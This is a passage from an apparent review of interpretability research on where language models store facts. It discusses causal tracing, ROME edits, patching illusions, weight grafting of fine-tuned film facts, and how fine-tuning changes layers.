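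Each fact may have been spread across every layer, so that editing any layer would change part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For ROME, tracing added 0.2 points.

Their explanation is that information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, the architecture allows many layers to store a fact, and training determines which ones do. Fine-tuning could then store facts in different layers from pretraining, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

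The two findings are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Middle layers can be good places to edit on average even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose the layer for that fact.

Average tracing effects don't always match average editing success either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the two across layers in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked well at layers beyond those that tracing identified. Two other localization methods gave results similar to tracing in Dream, so a quirk of tracing is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

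Tracing may assign the same fact to different layers depending on the prompt. Using the same weights each time, Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" to layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". They report only a few examples of this kind.

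### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a finer form of patching, which replaces only the part of a vector that lies along one direction. If u is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

h + [(h_source − h) · u] u

Copying an activation's component along a direction u from one prompt to another can change the model's answer even when u does not normally represent the relevant information, so researchers may wrongly conclude that it does. This can happen when u is a mixture of two directions, neither of which normally carries that information to the answer. The first, a causally disconnected direction, differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The second, a dormant direction, could affect the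 output but has practically the same value on all ordinary prompts. Because the prompts differ along the disconnected direction, patching along u also changes the activation along the dormant one, which changes the answer.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The component h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ alone carries x to the output. With x = 1, h is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 3 changes h to (2, 1, 1) and the output to 3. Replacing h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ at 1.

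Many of the dimensions inside an MLP are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect its output. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its internal dimensions are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a task in which GPT-2 Small must supply the right name. The prompt says that Mary and John went to a store, then stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, so the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little to this task, but patching one direction in it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name. Without the disconnected part of the direction, patching removed only 13.5%, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the preference. By contrast, patching a direction in the residual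 stream reversed the preference with or without its disconnected part. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, which shows that such a direction can exist regardless of what the MLP has learned.

The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" could change the model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome". Removing the disconnected part of that direction, or patching the whole MLP activation instead, eliminated the effect.

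They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit was approximately equivalent to intervening on a single direction. Removing the disconnected part of that direction cut the rewrite score to less than 0.001. This suggests how edits could succeed at layers where tracing doesn't place the fact. An edit can open a pathway through an MLP that played no part in recalling the original answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that this notion of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no agreed definition of a true explanation, and that rotating the axes of the toy network makes the supposedly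 illusory direction look like the working one. The dispute matters for interpreting directions inside an MLP, but much less for editing, because the formula for a rank-one edit would work at a layer with no role in recall whichever side is right.

### How the method shapes the peak

Tracing results also depend on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted the subject either by adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, or by substituting a similar subject, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They then restored five adjacent MLPs at a time at the last subject token. Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but substitution did not. Across various numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as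 high with noise as with substitution.

Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak, possibly because restoring a whole group stops corrupted information from flowing through it. For groups of three, five and ten MLPs under noise, the joint effect peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP at a time, they found only a weak peak at layer 15.

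Even the importance of the last subject token varied with the measure. With substituted subjects, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times that at the subject's middle tokens when measured by the probability of the correct answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by the gap between the scores of the correct and substituted answers.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training, so its components stop working normally. As evidence, they report that in the task with Mary and John, certain attention heads normally gave an average of 58% of their attention to the correct name, but under noise they gave 26% to that name and 21% to the other.

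Alternatively, the two methods may trace different things. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so substituting one for the other preserves that information, whereas noise can destroy it. The peak under noise might then reflect both how the model recognises what kind of thing the subject is and how it recalls the city.

A reasonable change of method can flatten the middle-layer peak, so the peak is weak evidence that those layers store facts. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the results under noise are illusory, though, and on some arithmetic tasks substitution gave the sharper peak.

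### What would support a claim about location

A basic test of localization is to make the same edit elsewhere in the model and see if it works just as well. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tried this with truthfulness, a broad behaviour rather than a single fact, in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an existing method, they selected the 16 heads whose activations best let probes distinguish true answers from false ones, and shifted those activations in the "true" direction. This raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers far more than the same shift in random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

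This result is weaker evidence that the selected heads control truthfulness than it seems, because the method used the same activations to choose the heads and to construct the shift. The shift may simply have suited those heads better. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random sets often did as well as the selected heads, and about as well as an edit to every head. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were just as effective on their own, though none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

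Wang and Veitch conclude that a location has no special interest if a random one works equally well, and that a heuristic edit can't rule out that possibility. The strictest standard would require showing that the location is unique, or at least necessary. The same control applies to individual facts, although their experiment doesn't show that facts behave like truthfulness. A researcher who edits "Paris" at a layer chosen by tracing should try equally hard to edit it at other layers.

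Much of the evidence holds despite these criticisms. Hase and colleagues maintain that tracing has helped to reveal the role of early and middle MLP outputs at the last subject token, and that it provides information about a model's vectors, which is a separate matter from where to edit. Experiments that blocked MLP outputs in several model families still support a role for MLPs in recalling pretrained facts, because they measured damage to recall and didn't rely on successful edits. The criticisms most weaken the evidence from ROME's success in the middle layers, which had seemed to confirm the tracing results independently.

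Stronger designs patch in both directions to test necessity as well as sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda use simple circuits to explain why one test isn't enough. Suppose two components feed into a third, which produces the answer.

| How the answer depends on the two components | Restoring one of them | Corrupting one of them |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, so the test misses them | The answer fails, so the test finds them |
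| It needs only one of them | The answer returns, so the test finds them | No effect, so the test misses them |

If a model can recall a fact by either of two pathways, blocking only one will make that pathway look irrelevant, so the researcher has to block both together. Disabling an attention head can also lead another head to take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

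Sufficiency tests can mislead in a different way, by overstating the role of late components. A vector restored at layer 20 includes everything that layers 1 to 19 added in the clean run, so it may bring back the answer even if layer 20 did nothing.

Controls with random weights or unrelated prompts help rule out other explanations. If a direction works as well in an MLP with random weights, its success isn't evidence of what the trained MLP stores. If a vector from a prompt about bicycles restores "Paris" as well as one from a prompt about France, the patch may just be repairing damage from the noise rather than supplying the fact. Makelov and colleagues also recommend looking for directions in the residual stream instead of inside an MLP, because every update at a token position passes through the stream.

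### The trouble with patching fine-tuned facts

Researchers studying a fine-tuned fact usually have the base model as well, so they could run "The capital of Andoria is" through both models and copy vectors from one to the other. Nief and colleagues explain why the results would be hard to interpret.

Suppose that copying the last-position vector after layer 20 from the fine-tuned model makes the base model answer "Copperton". Layer 20 may have retrieved the name, or an early MLP may have added it at "Andoria" and attention may have moved it to the last position in an earlier layer. The copied vector replaces everything the base model had computed at that position, and it contains the name in either case, so the experiment can't distinguish a component that retrieves the fact from one that passes it along.

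Copying in the opposite direction doesn't solve the problem. If a researcher puts the base model's last-position vector into the fine-tuned model after layer 5, all the later layers still have their fine-tuned weights and may recover "Copperton" anyway. The copy may also remove information that helps attention select what to bring from "Andoria". If the copy is made after layer 25 instead, it may erase a name that attention has already brought to the last position. The answer would then disappear even if fine-tuning hadn't changed layer 25's weights.

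The last-position vector should contain the new answer by the late layers, whether the model added it early at the subject or retrieved it late. Patching at that position would therefore make late layers look important in either case. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to change a component's weights without overwriting the vector it receives, as weight grafting does.

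## Two pathways for recalling fine-tuned facts

A fine-tuned model could retrieve "Copperton" while it processes "Andoria", or only at the last position, just before it answers. Nief and colleagues tested both possibilities by using the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the base model's weights at the others. They found that models use both pathways, and that either can sometimes produce the answer alone. An earlier version of their paper, *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), reports the same main finding.

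### How dynamic weight grafting works

The facts in these experiments are about films. One is that an invented film called *The Day* stars two real actors, Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole. A model that has learned this should predict "Annette" after "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with".

The grafting program feeds the prompt to the model one token at a time. At each token it does the following:

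1. It checks the mask to see which components should use fine-tuned weights at this position.
2. It loads those weights and leaves the base weights in all the other components.
3. It runs the token through every layer and saves the keys and values that attention computes for it.
4. It restores the base weights and moves on to the next token.

These keys and values belong to attention and have nothing to do with the key-value pairs of an MLP. Later tokens use them to look back at earlier ones. For a single attention head, the output at position t is

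attn(t) = O Σⱼ aₜⱼ vⱼ, where the weight aₜⱼ grows with qₜ · kⱼ

The query qₜ and the output matrix O come from the weights in use at position t, while each key kⱼ and value vⱼ come from the weights in use at the earlier position j. If only the last position has fine-tuned weights, its query is fine-tuned, but the keys and values from earlier positions come from the base model.

The mask can switch all the weights at a position (position grafting) or only certain matrices (component grafting). In most experiments, grafted positions also use the fine-tuned token vectors, while the base model's unembedding matrix produces the final scores. Using the fine-tuned unembedding instead gave very similar results.

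The method could easily have failed, since a fine-tuned layer may receive vectors from base layers that it never received during training. The mixed models often answered correctly, but they sometimes put most of their probability on punctuation or words like "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing the layers leaves a model uncertain, which shifts probability toward tokens that are common in any text.

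*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses "grafting" differently, to mean training a weight change on a base model and then adding it to the instruct version.

### The film facts

Nief and colleagues generated three datasets of 1,000 film records each. The first had invented films with real actors, the second had invented films and actors, and the third had real films and actors but shuffled who appeared in which film. They turned each record into five article-style texts and five shorter texts (two question-answer pairs and three statements). Each dataset had just under 10,000 training examples.

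They then fully fine-tuned four models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 1.1 2B. This Gemma is a chat model that had already been post-trained, so "base" means only that it hadn't yet been trained on the film data. Training made up to ten passes over 80% of the examples. If the split was random, each film appeared about 80 times at most in a model's training, always in one of a few fixed wordings.

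The main test prompt follows the pattern "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with". The first actor is the subject, and the co-star is the object. The prompt doesn't name the film, so a real actor's true co-stars, whom the model may know from pretraining, would also fit. Only the co-star from the fine-tuning data counts as correct.

Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. They used this measure, top-5 accuracy, because the prompt is open-ended. The model might reasonably continue with "a" or the film's title, and a name such as Robert can begin with several different tokens.

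### Which positions restore the fact

In the example prompt, the subject position is "Sarah Alexander", the middle positions are "starred in a movie", and the last position is "with". The table gives results for this kind of prompt. Nief and colleagues report exact percentages for only some combinations.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | Near zero |
| Subject | Partial; 28% in GPT-2 XL |
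| Last | Partial; 53% in Gemma |
| Subject and last | Full or nearly full recovery in all four models |
| Middle | Near zero in all four models |
| Middle and last | Better than last alone, except in Gemma |
| Subject and middle | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| All | 100% in Gemma |

Using fine-tuned weights at just the subject and the last position is almost enough to restore the fact. The model can process the words in between, "starred in a movie", with base weights and lose little or nothing. When only those middle words get fine-tuned weights, the model does no better than if it had never been fine-tuned on the film data. In five printed examples of this from GPT-2 XL, the correct name never had a probability above 0.3%.

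In GPT-2 XL, the correct co-star ranked in the top five for 28% of the facts, even though the model used fine-tuned weights only while processing the subject. At "with", it used weights from a model that had never encountered the film. This is evidence for the enrichment pathway, because it shows that the mechanism GPT-2 XL learned in pretraining for reading out facts can also work on a fact added later.

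Gemma's 53% is evidence for the recall pathway. The base weights processed "Sarah Alexander", so the vectors at her name could not contain anything learned from the film data. The fine-tuned weights at "with" had to produce "Annette" from those vectors.

The evidence for enrichment alone is narrower than the evidence for the two pathways together, because enrichment alone contributed much to recall only in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, Pythia and Gemma, accuracy was near zero when every position except the last had fine-tuned weights. Whatever fine-tuning added at the subject in these models was therefore rarely usable on this prompt unless the last position had fine-tuned weights too.

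The last token in this prompt, "with", also helps express the relation, so the fact might be tied to that word rather than to the position just before the answer. Nief and colleagues therefore also used a prompt that asks who starred in a movie alongside the actor and then begins the answer with "An actor named". Its last token, "named", has no particular connection with co-starring. The results were similar, so the position seems to matter more than the word.

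Top-5 scoring makes the individual pathways look stronger than they would look to someone using the model. Nief and colleagues print five examples from Gemma with only the last position grafted:

| Correct token | Probability | Rank | Most probable token |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Elizabeth | 4.0% | 4 | Julie (49.5%) |
| Uta | 0.8% | 5 | John (90.1%) |
| Jennifer | 70.6% | 1 | Jennifer (70.6%) |
| Marcia | 1.7% | below 10 | John (15.2%) |
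| Heather | 3.5% | 2 | Ly (91.6%) |

Four of the five count as correct, but the model would normally have given the right name only once. In the "Uta" case, it gave "John" a fairly high probability. The right token still ranks far above almost everything else in a vocabulary of many thousands, so the last position has clearly retrieved something about the film, though not well enough to answer reliably. The pattern across positions held when Nief and colleagues counted only the top token, but each pathway alone was weaker.

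Nief and colleagues also tried a gentler training recipe, because the main one made these small models forget some of what they had known. The gentler recipe used a tenth of the learning rate and added 10,000 examples of web text and film reviews. The results were similar, except that enrichment or recall alone restored fewer facts, so a figure such as 53% depends partly on how aggressively the model was trained.

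### Separating the fact from the task

Position grafting doesn't distinguish between attention and MLPs, because it switches all the weights at a position. It also doesn't distinguish the fact from everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of sentences about co-stars learns that a name follows "starred in a movie with" and that the actor at the start of the sentence matters. This knowledge would help with any film.

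To separate the two, Nief and colleagues needed a model that had learned the task without the facts they were testing. They got one using the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that language models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their experiment, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes it, used invented celebrities. A model might learn that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", always with the name before the description. When the researchers gave it the description first, it was no more likely to produce her name than a random one.

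The training objective helps explain this failure. A left-to-right model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, training on the sentence "A is B" therefore reinforces predicting B when A is in the context. It doesn't directly reinforce predicting A from B.

Co-starring suits this kind of experiment because it is symmetrical. Suppose one model's training texts always name Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett, as in "A new movie stars Tom Cruise and Josh Hartnett", while a second model's texts use both orders. Given "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with", only the second model can be expected to answer "Tom". Nief and colleagues call the first model the task model and the second the relation model. Both have seen the same names, films and kinds of sentence, and the main difference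 is that the task model lacks the link from Hartnett to Cruise.

This comparison assumes that the model stores the two directions as separate facts. If they shared some weights, the task model would already have the shared part, and the experiment would wrongly count it as knowledge of the task. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides some support for the assumption. It studied training methods that overcome the reversal curse and still found signs that models stored the forward and reverse directions as distinct entries. But those methods hide tokens and train the model to fill them in, so the result may not carry over exactly to ordinary fine-tuning.

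### What the recall pathway consists of

Nief and colleagues first grafted weights from the relation model into the task model at the last position. These weights came from parts of attention, the MLPs, or both. They report results for Gemma and Llama, the models with strong recall.

Within attention, the output matrix O, which determines what attention writes into the residual stream, mattered most. Grafting only O and the MLPs worked nearly as well as grafting all of attention and the MLPs, so the query, key and value matrices at the last position added little that the task model didn't already have.

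Most of this effect came from the last quarter of the model, about the last four layers in Llama and the last four or five in Gemma. O was important there. When Nief and colleagues grafted the MLPs without it, top-5 accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

They infer that fine-tuning changes O so that it triggers the right response from the late MLPs, which then produce the name. This is plausible, since each layer's MLP receives what attention has just written. But O could also write part of the answer directly into the residual stream, and the MLPs could add the rest. Their results show that both O and the late MLPs matter, but not what each contributes to the answer.

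A second experiment combined three models. Nief and colleagues started from a base model that had seen none of the film data. They gave it the task model's attention and the relation model's O matrices and MLPs at the last position in the upper half of the layers. They then swapped in various components of the task model at the subject position.

Recall depended on having the task model's attention weights at the subject as well. With them, Nief and colleagues reported 63% recovery. These weights cannot have supplied the answer, because the task model had never learned to go from Josh Hartnett to Tom Cruise.

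The attention formula suggests that the task model's attention weights may have helped retrieve the subject without adding anything about Tom Cruise. The keys and values for "Josh Hartnett" come from the weights in use at that position. If those are the base model's weights, the query at "with" may not attend to the subject, or the information it retrieves may not be in the form that the late layers were trained to use.

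This makes the position results harder to interpret. Gemma got 53% of the film facts right with fine-tuned weights at the last position, and nearly all of them when the subject had fine-tuned weights too. Some of that difference may come from better communication between the two positions rather than from enrichment, in which case the subject's vector would not need to contain the co-star's name. The 28% for GPT-2 XL doesn't have this problem, because the last position had only base weights and the answer had to come from the subject.

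The recall pathway partly fits the common summary that fine-tuned facts are shortcuts in later layers or attention. For Gemma and Llama, relation-specific changes in the last quarter of the model account for much of the recall at the last position. One of the two components involved is part of attention, but the other is the MLP, which in the common summary stores only pretrained facts. The summary also omits the enrichment pathway. Nief and colleagues ran no comparable component experiments on that pathway, so their results don't show which layers or matrices at the subject hold the new fact.

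### Differences between models

The four models are alike in needing the subject and the last position, but they differ in how far each pathway gets alone.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | MLP type | Recall pathway alone |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | Ungated | Weaker |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 32 | Ungated | Weaker |
| Gemma 1.1 | 2.2 billion | 18 | Gated | Stronger |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.2 billion | 16 | Gated | Stronger |

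Nief and colleagues suggest that the newer models, Gemma and Llama, have more expressive attention, which lets them recover more at the last position. They also suggest that GPT-2 XL has the strongest enrichment pathway because it has the most layers. Both ideas are guesses. Gemma and Llama are also the two shallowest models and the two with gated MLPs, and all four models had different training data. Four models are too few to tell these explanations apart. Size seems an unlikely explanation, because the smallest model and the second largest have strong recall, while the largest has weak recall.

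In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, the words between the subject and the last position also contributed. The models recalled the co-star much better with fine-tuned weights at the middle and last positions than at the last position alone, even though the subject had only base weights. They must therefore have begun to retrieve the co-star, or at least prepared to, at words such as "starred" and "movie". Nief and colleagues suggest that positions before the last can also extract facts from an enriched subject and pass them on. They didn't investigate this route, though it is relevant to how much redundancy a fine-tuned fact has.

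Models also differ in how they recall pretrained facts. Choe and colleagues found that early attention at the subject played a larger part in Qwen models than in most GPT and Llama models. A difference between Gemma's recall of a film fact and GPT-2 XL's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location could therefore come from the models rather than from when they learned the facts. Of the four models here, GPT-2 XL offers the closest comparison, because much of the research on pretrained facts also used it.

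### Overwritten facts and real films

The results were similar for all three datasets. It made little difference whether the actors were real or invented, although a model has a great deal of pretrained knowledge about real actors and none about invented ones. This surprised Nief and colleagues. They were also surprised that overwriting existing information, as with the real films whose casts were shuffled, looked much like adding new information.

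However, the shuffled dataset is a fairly weak test of overwriting. Keanu Reeves has starred in many films, so the prompt "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" has many true completions, and a model can learn another co-star without losing the others. Models this small may also never have learned the casts of many of the films. Training a model to say that the capital of France is Lyon would conflict with a single well-known answer, and the pathways could look different.

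Nief and colleagues limit the conclusion to narrow contexts. They note that in earlier work on model editing, updates of this kind did not carry over to other contexts, so a model that produces "Annette" after one prompt may not use the fact elsewhere.

They repeated the position experiment on more natural text, fine-tuning Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model came out. A language model wrote five rephrasings of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at the subject and last positions again restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them at all the other positions gave the same result as the base model.

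Each pathway alone was weaker than with the synthetic films, so Nief and colleagues also counted answers in the top 50. Twenty articles is a small sample, and Gemma may have been trained on text about some of the films from before their release. Still, the result makes it less likely that the need for both positions comes from the templates. The ability of one pathway to recall a fact alone may depend more on the templates, since it was weaker here and also under gentler training.

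### Comparison with pretrained recall

These results best match Geva and colleagues' three-step account of how models recall pretrained facts, in which the model enriches its representation of the subject, carries the relation to the last position, and extracts the answer there.

| Stage | Pretrained facts | Fine-tuned film facts |
|---|---|---|
| At the subject | Early and middle MLPs add associations | Fine-tuned weights can add the co-star; the layers and components are unknown |
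| Between the subject and last position | Attention carries the relation to the last position | Base weights are enough if the other two positions have fine-tuned weights |
| At the last position | Mostly attention extracts the answer, sometimes MLPs | Base weights can extract it from an enriched subject; fine-tuned O matrices and late MLPs can also supply it |

Fine-tuned and pretrained facts seem to be represented in a similar way at the subject. GPT-2 XL could recall new co-stars when every later position used the base weights, so fine-tuning must have put them into the subject's vector in a form those weights could use. This doesn't show that fine-tuning used the same MLPs as pretraining, or any MLPs.

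The model also seems to pass along the relation using mechanisms it already had from pretraining. A base model already has to predict that an actor's name will follow "starred in a movie with", and the fine-tuned model could recall the film facts without fine-tuned weights at the middle words, as long as both other positions had them.

The accounts appear to disagree about the last position. Geva and colleagues found that attention usually extracts a pretrained fact, and that disabling attention did more damage than disabling MLPs. Nief and colleagues found that O and the MLPs needed to change for a new fact, but most of attention didn't. Both findings can be true, because a part of the model can be essential for recalling a fact without having changed when the model learned it. Disabling attention stops the last position from attending to the subject at all, which should damage recall wherever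 the fact is stored. Grafting keeps attention working and replaces only what it learned about a particular pair of actors.

Geva and colleagues found signs of pretrained facts in attention's value and output matrices, so a fine-tuned fact that depends partly on the output matrix (O) could be using similar mappings.

Models can also recall pretrained facts without direct access to the subject. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position of GPT-2 XL from attending to the subject, the share of queries for which the answer ranked first in some attention layer's output fell by more than half, to 30.2%. The remaining cases may have occurred because information about the subject had already reached other words. Nief and colleagues' results for the middle positions in the same model would fit this explanation. The queries for which the answer ranked first in the output of an MLP at the last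 position might be the pretrained counterpart of recall through late MLPs, although these rankings measure a component's output and don't show where the fact is stored.

The last position may be able to recall more facts from an unenriched subject when the model learned them in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. In Gemma, using fine-tuned weights at the last position alone put the correct answer among the top five predictions for over half of the film facts. Nief and colleagues did not graft pretrained facts, so there is no comparable figure for those. They also tested only facts that take a single step to retrieve, in models with fewer than three billion parameters, and note that larger models may work differently.

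To graft a pretrained fact such as France's capital, researchers could use an intermediate pretraining checkpoint as the base model. To separate that fact from everything else the model learned after the checkpoint, they would also need some equivalent of the task model, trained on similar text about countries and their capitals but without France's.

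## Which layers fine-tuning changes, and in what order

Fine-tuning usually changes the vectors in a model's later layers more than those in earlier ones. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran the same 290 inputs through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the vectors at seven depths. At each depth, let X hold the vectors from before fine-tuning and Y those from after, with one row per input and both matrices centred and scaled to the same size. The main measure of change was

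Δ = ‖X − YR‖

where R is the rotation or reflection that brings Y closest to X. A value of zero means that fine-tuning did no more than rotate or reflect the vectors, and √2 means that the two sets are essentially unrelated. Billa then fitted a line through the seven values, so a positive slope means that the change grows towards the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, which covered nine models and several training objectives. The one exception was almost flat. This count slightly overstates the result, because 38 of the runs froze the lower half of the model, which practically guarantees a positive slope. But 151 of the other 152 runs also had a positive slope. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. The change was much more concentrated in some models than in others. The last of the seven depths accounted for 98% of the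 total change in GPT-2 Medium and 47% in Pythia 160M.

### Gradient sizes

This pattern might mean that new information belongs in late layers, but it could also be a side effect of training. Training passes an error signal, the gradient, back from the output through the layers, and those closest to the output tend to receive larger updates.

To separate the two explanations, Billa repeated some runs with an "equal-step" control. After each training step, the program rescaled every layer's update so that its size was one thousandth of the size of that layer's weights. The direction of the update stayed the same. If larger updates were the whole reason for the slope, it should now disappear. These are the slopes for ordinary next-token training, the objective most relevant to learning facts from text:

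| Model | Standard training | Equal-step |
|---|---:|---:|
| OPT 125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen 350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

Gradient sizes seem to explain the whole slope in Pythia, part of it in CodeGen and none of it in OPT or GPT-2. Billa connects this difference to layer design. In OPT and GPT-2, the MLP receives attention's output, while in Pythia and CodeGen the two run in parallel. The difference did not hold in larger models, though. Under the same control, the slope was 0.099 in OPT 1.3B and 0.265 in Pythia 1.4B.

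Even a slope that remains after the control doesn't show that the late layers' weights hold more of the new information. Equal weight changes across layers could add up in the residual stream to a larger difference near the output, although this didn't happen in Pythia 160M.

Billa trained models on Wikipedia text but never tested whether they had learned particular facts. Most of the change near the output could affect style or format, while the facts depend on smaller changes in earlier layers. Testing this requires removing parts of the weight change and checking whether the model still recalls the facts.

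### Teaching Andoria's capital in two ways

Zhang and colleagues did this with their invented countries. The dataset has 20 capitals and 20 animals that those capitals are famous for, so a model learns both (Andoria, capital, Copperton) and (Copperton, famous for, lion). They wrote the facts in two ways and fine-tuned separate models on each version.

The direct texts state a fact outright, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The indirect texts only imply it. One template assigns a colour to each of four cities, with green for Copperton, and then says that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. The colours change from passage to passage. The other two templates are multiple-choice questions whose answer is a letter.

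Training on the direct text rewards the model for producing "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is". Training on the colour passage rewards it for producing "green", which it can't do reliably unless it uses that fact to identify the capital and then finds the city's colour.

Zhang and colleagues describe the direct texts as teaching mostly "co-occurrence statistics", meaning which words appear together, and the indirect texts as teaching "factual associations". These labels are a little too neat, because Copperton still appears with Andoria more often than any other city does across many indirect passages, where the other cities are random. The more important difference is probably how the model has to use the fact.

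They tested for the two kinds of knowledge with two ratios:

comparison ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Northbridge | "The capital city of Andoria is")

negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

Northbridge stands for any other city in the dataset. A model that has only learned to associate the words should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near 1, because "Andoria" and "capital" make "Copperton" more likely whether or not the sentence contains "not". The models trained on direct texts showed this pattern, even though they had seen each fact in ten wordings. After indirect training, both ratios were clearly above 1. Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratios only for invented facts, so we can't tell what they would be for a pretrained fact such as France's capital.

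The models also answered questions about the facts. These are the accuracies for LLaMA 3 8B, in percent:

| Task | Example | Direct texts | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
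| Two-hop question | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The gap remained in a larger model. LLaMA 3 70B, trained with LoRA, scored 35.0 on two-hop questions after direct training and 91.2 after indirect training.

The multiple-choice comparison is unfair because two of the three indirect templates are multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues warn in their appendix that training on such a template makes the multiple-choice score meaningless. Practice with questions may have helped on other tasks too. The two-hop result is harder to explain this way, because none of the templates combined two facts. Indirect training also had the advantage on real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where LLaMA 3 8B answered 74.6% of multi-hop questions after indirect training and 61.3% after direct training.

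### Resetting the weight change

Zhang and colleagues then ran their layer-by-layer resets on these models and looked for the range of layers where accuracy changed most.

| Training texts | Simple questions depended mainly on | Multiple choice depended mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Middle layers | Lowest third |
| Indirect | Lowest third | Lowest third |

The other reasoning tasks also depended on the lowest third of the layers, wherever the model had done well enough for the test to be meaningful. So in the directly trained models, the weight change that produced "Copperton" in answer to a simple question was largely separate from the weaker one that helped with multiple choice.

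This doesn't fit the common summary, which puts pretrained facts in the middle layers. The shortcuts were in those layers, while the more usable fine-tuned facts were in the lowest third. Choe and colleagues found that blocking MLPs in roughly that lowest third did the most damage to pretrained facts in several models. A fine-tuned fact that a model can reason with may therefore be stored at about the same depth as a pretrained one.

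As with grafting, mismatched layers make the results harder to interpret. Restoring the lowest third of the layers to their base weights may make accuracy collapse even if the fact was stored elsewhere, because the upper layers had adapted to the altered output of the lower ones.

A layer's depth alone doesn't determine what kind of knowledge it holds. Zhang and colleagues also trained LLaMA 3 8B on the direct texts while allowing only about the lowest third of the layers to change. The model still got every simple question right, but it scored 51.2 on multiple choice and 40.5 on two-hop questions, about the same as with full fine-tuning. They conclude that the lower layers will learn the shortcut if no other layers can change.

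A procedure they call active forgetting did help. They fine-tuned the whole model, reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to the base weights, and then fine-tuned the whole model again on the same texts. They argue that the shortcut lets the model predict the training text almost perfectly, which leaves no error to learn from. Resetting the upper layers brings the error back while keeping whatever the lower layers have learned.

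| LLaMA 3 8B, direct texts | Multiple choice | Two-hop |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full fine-tuning | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Only the lowest third trained | 51.2 | 40.5 |
| Active forgetting | 71.3 | 51.2 |

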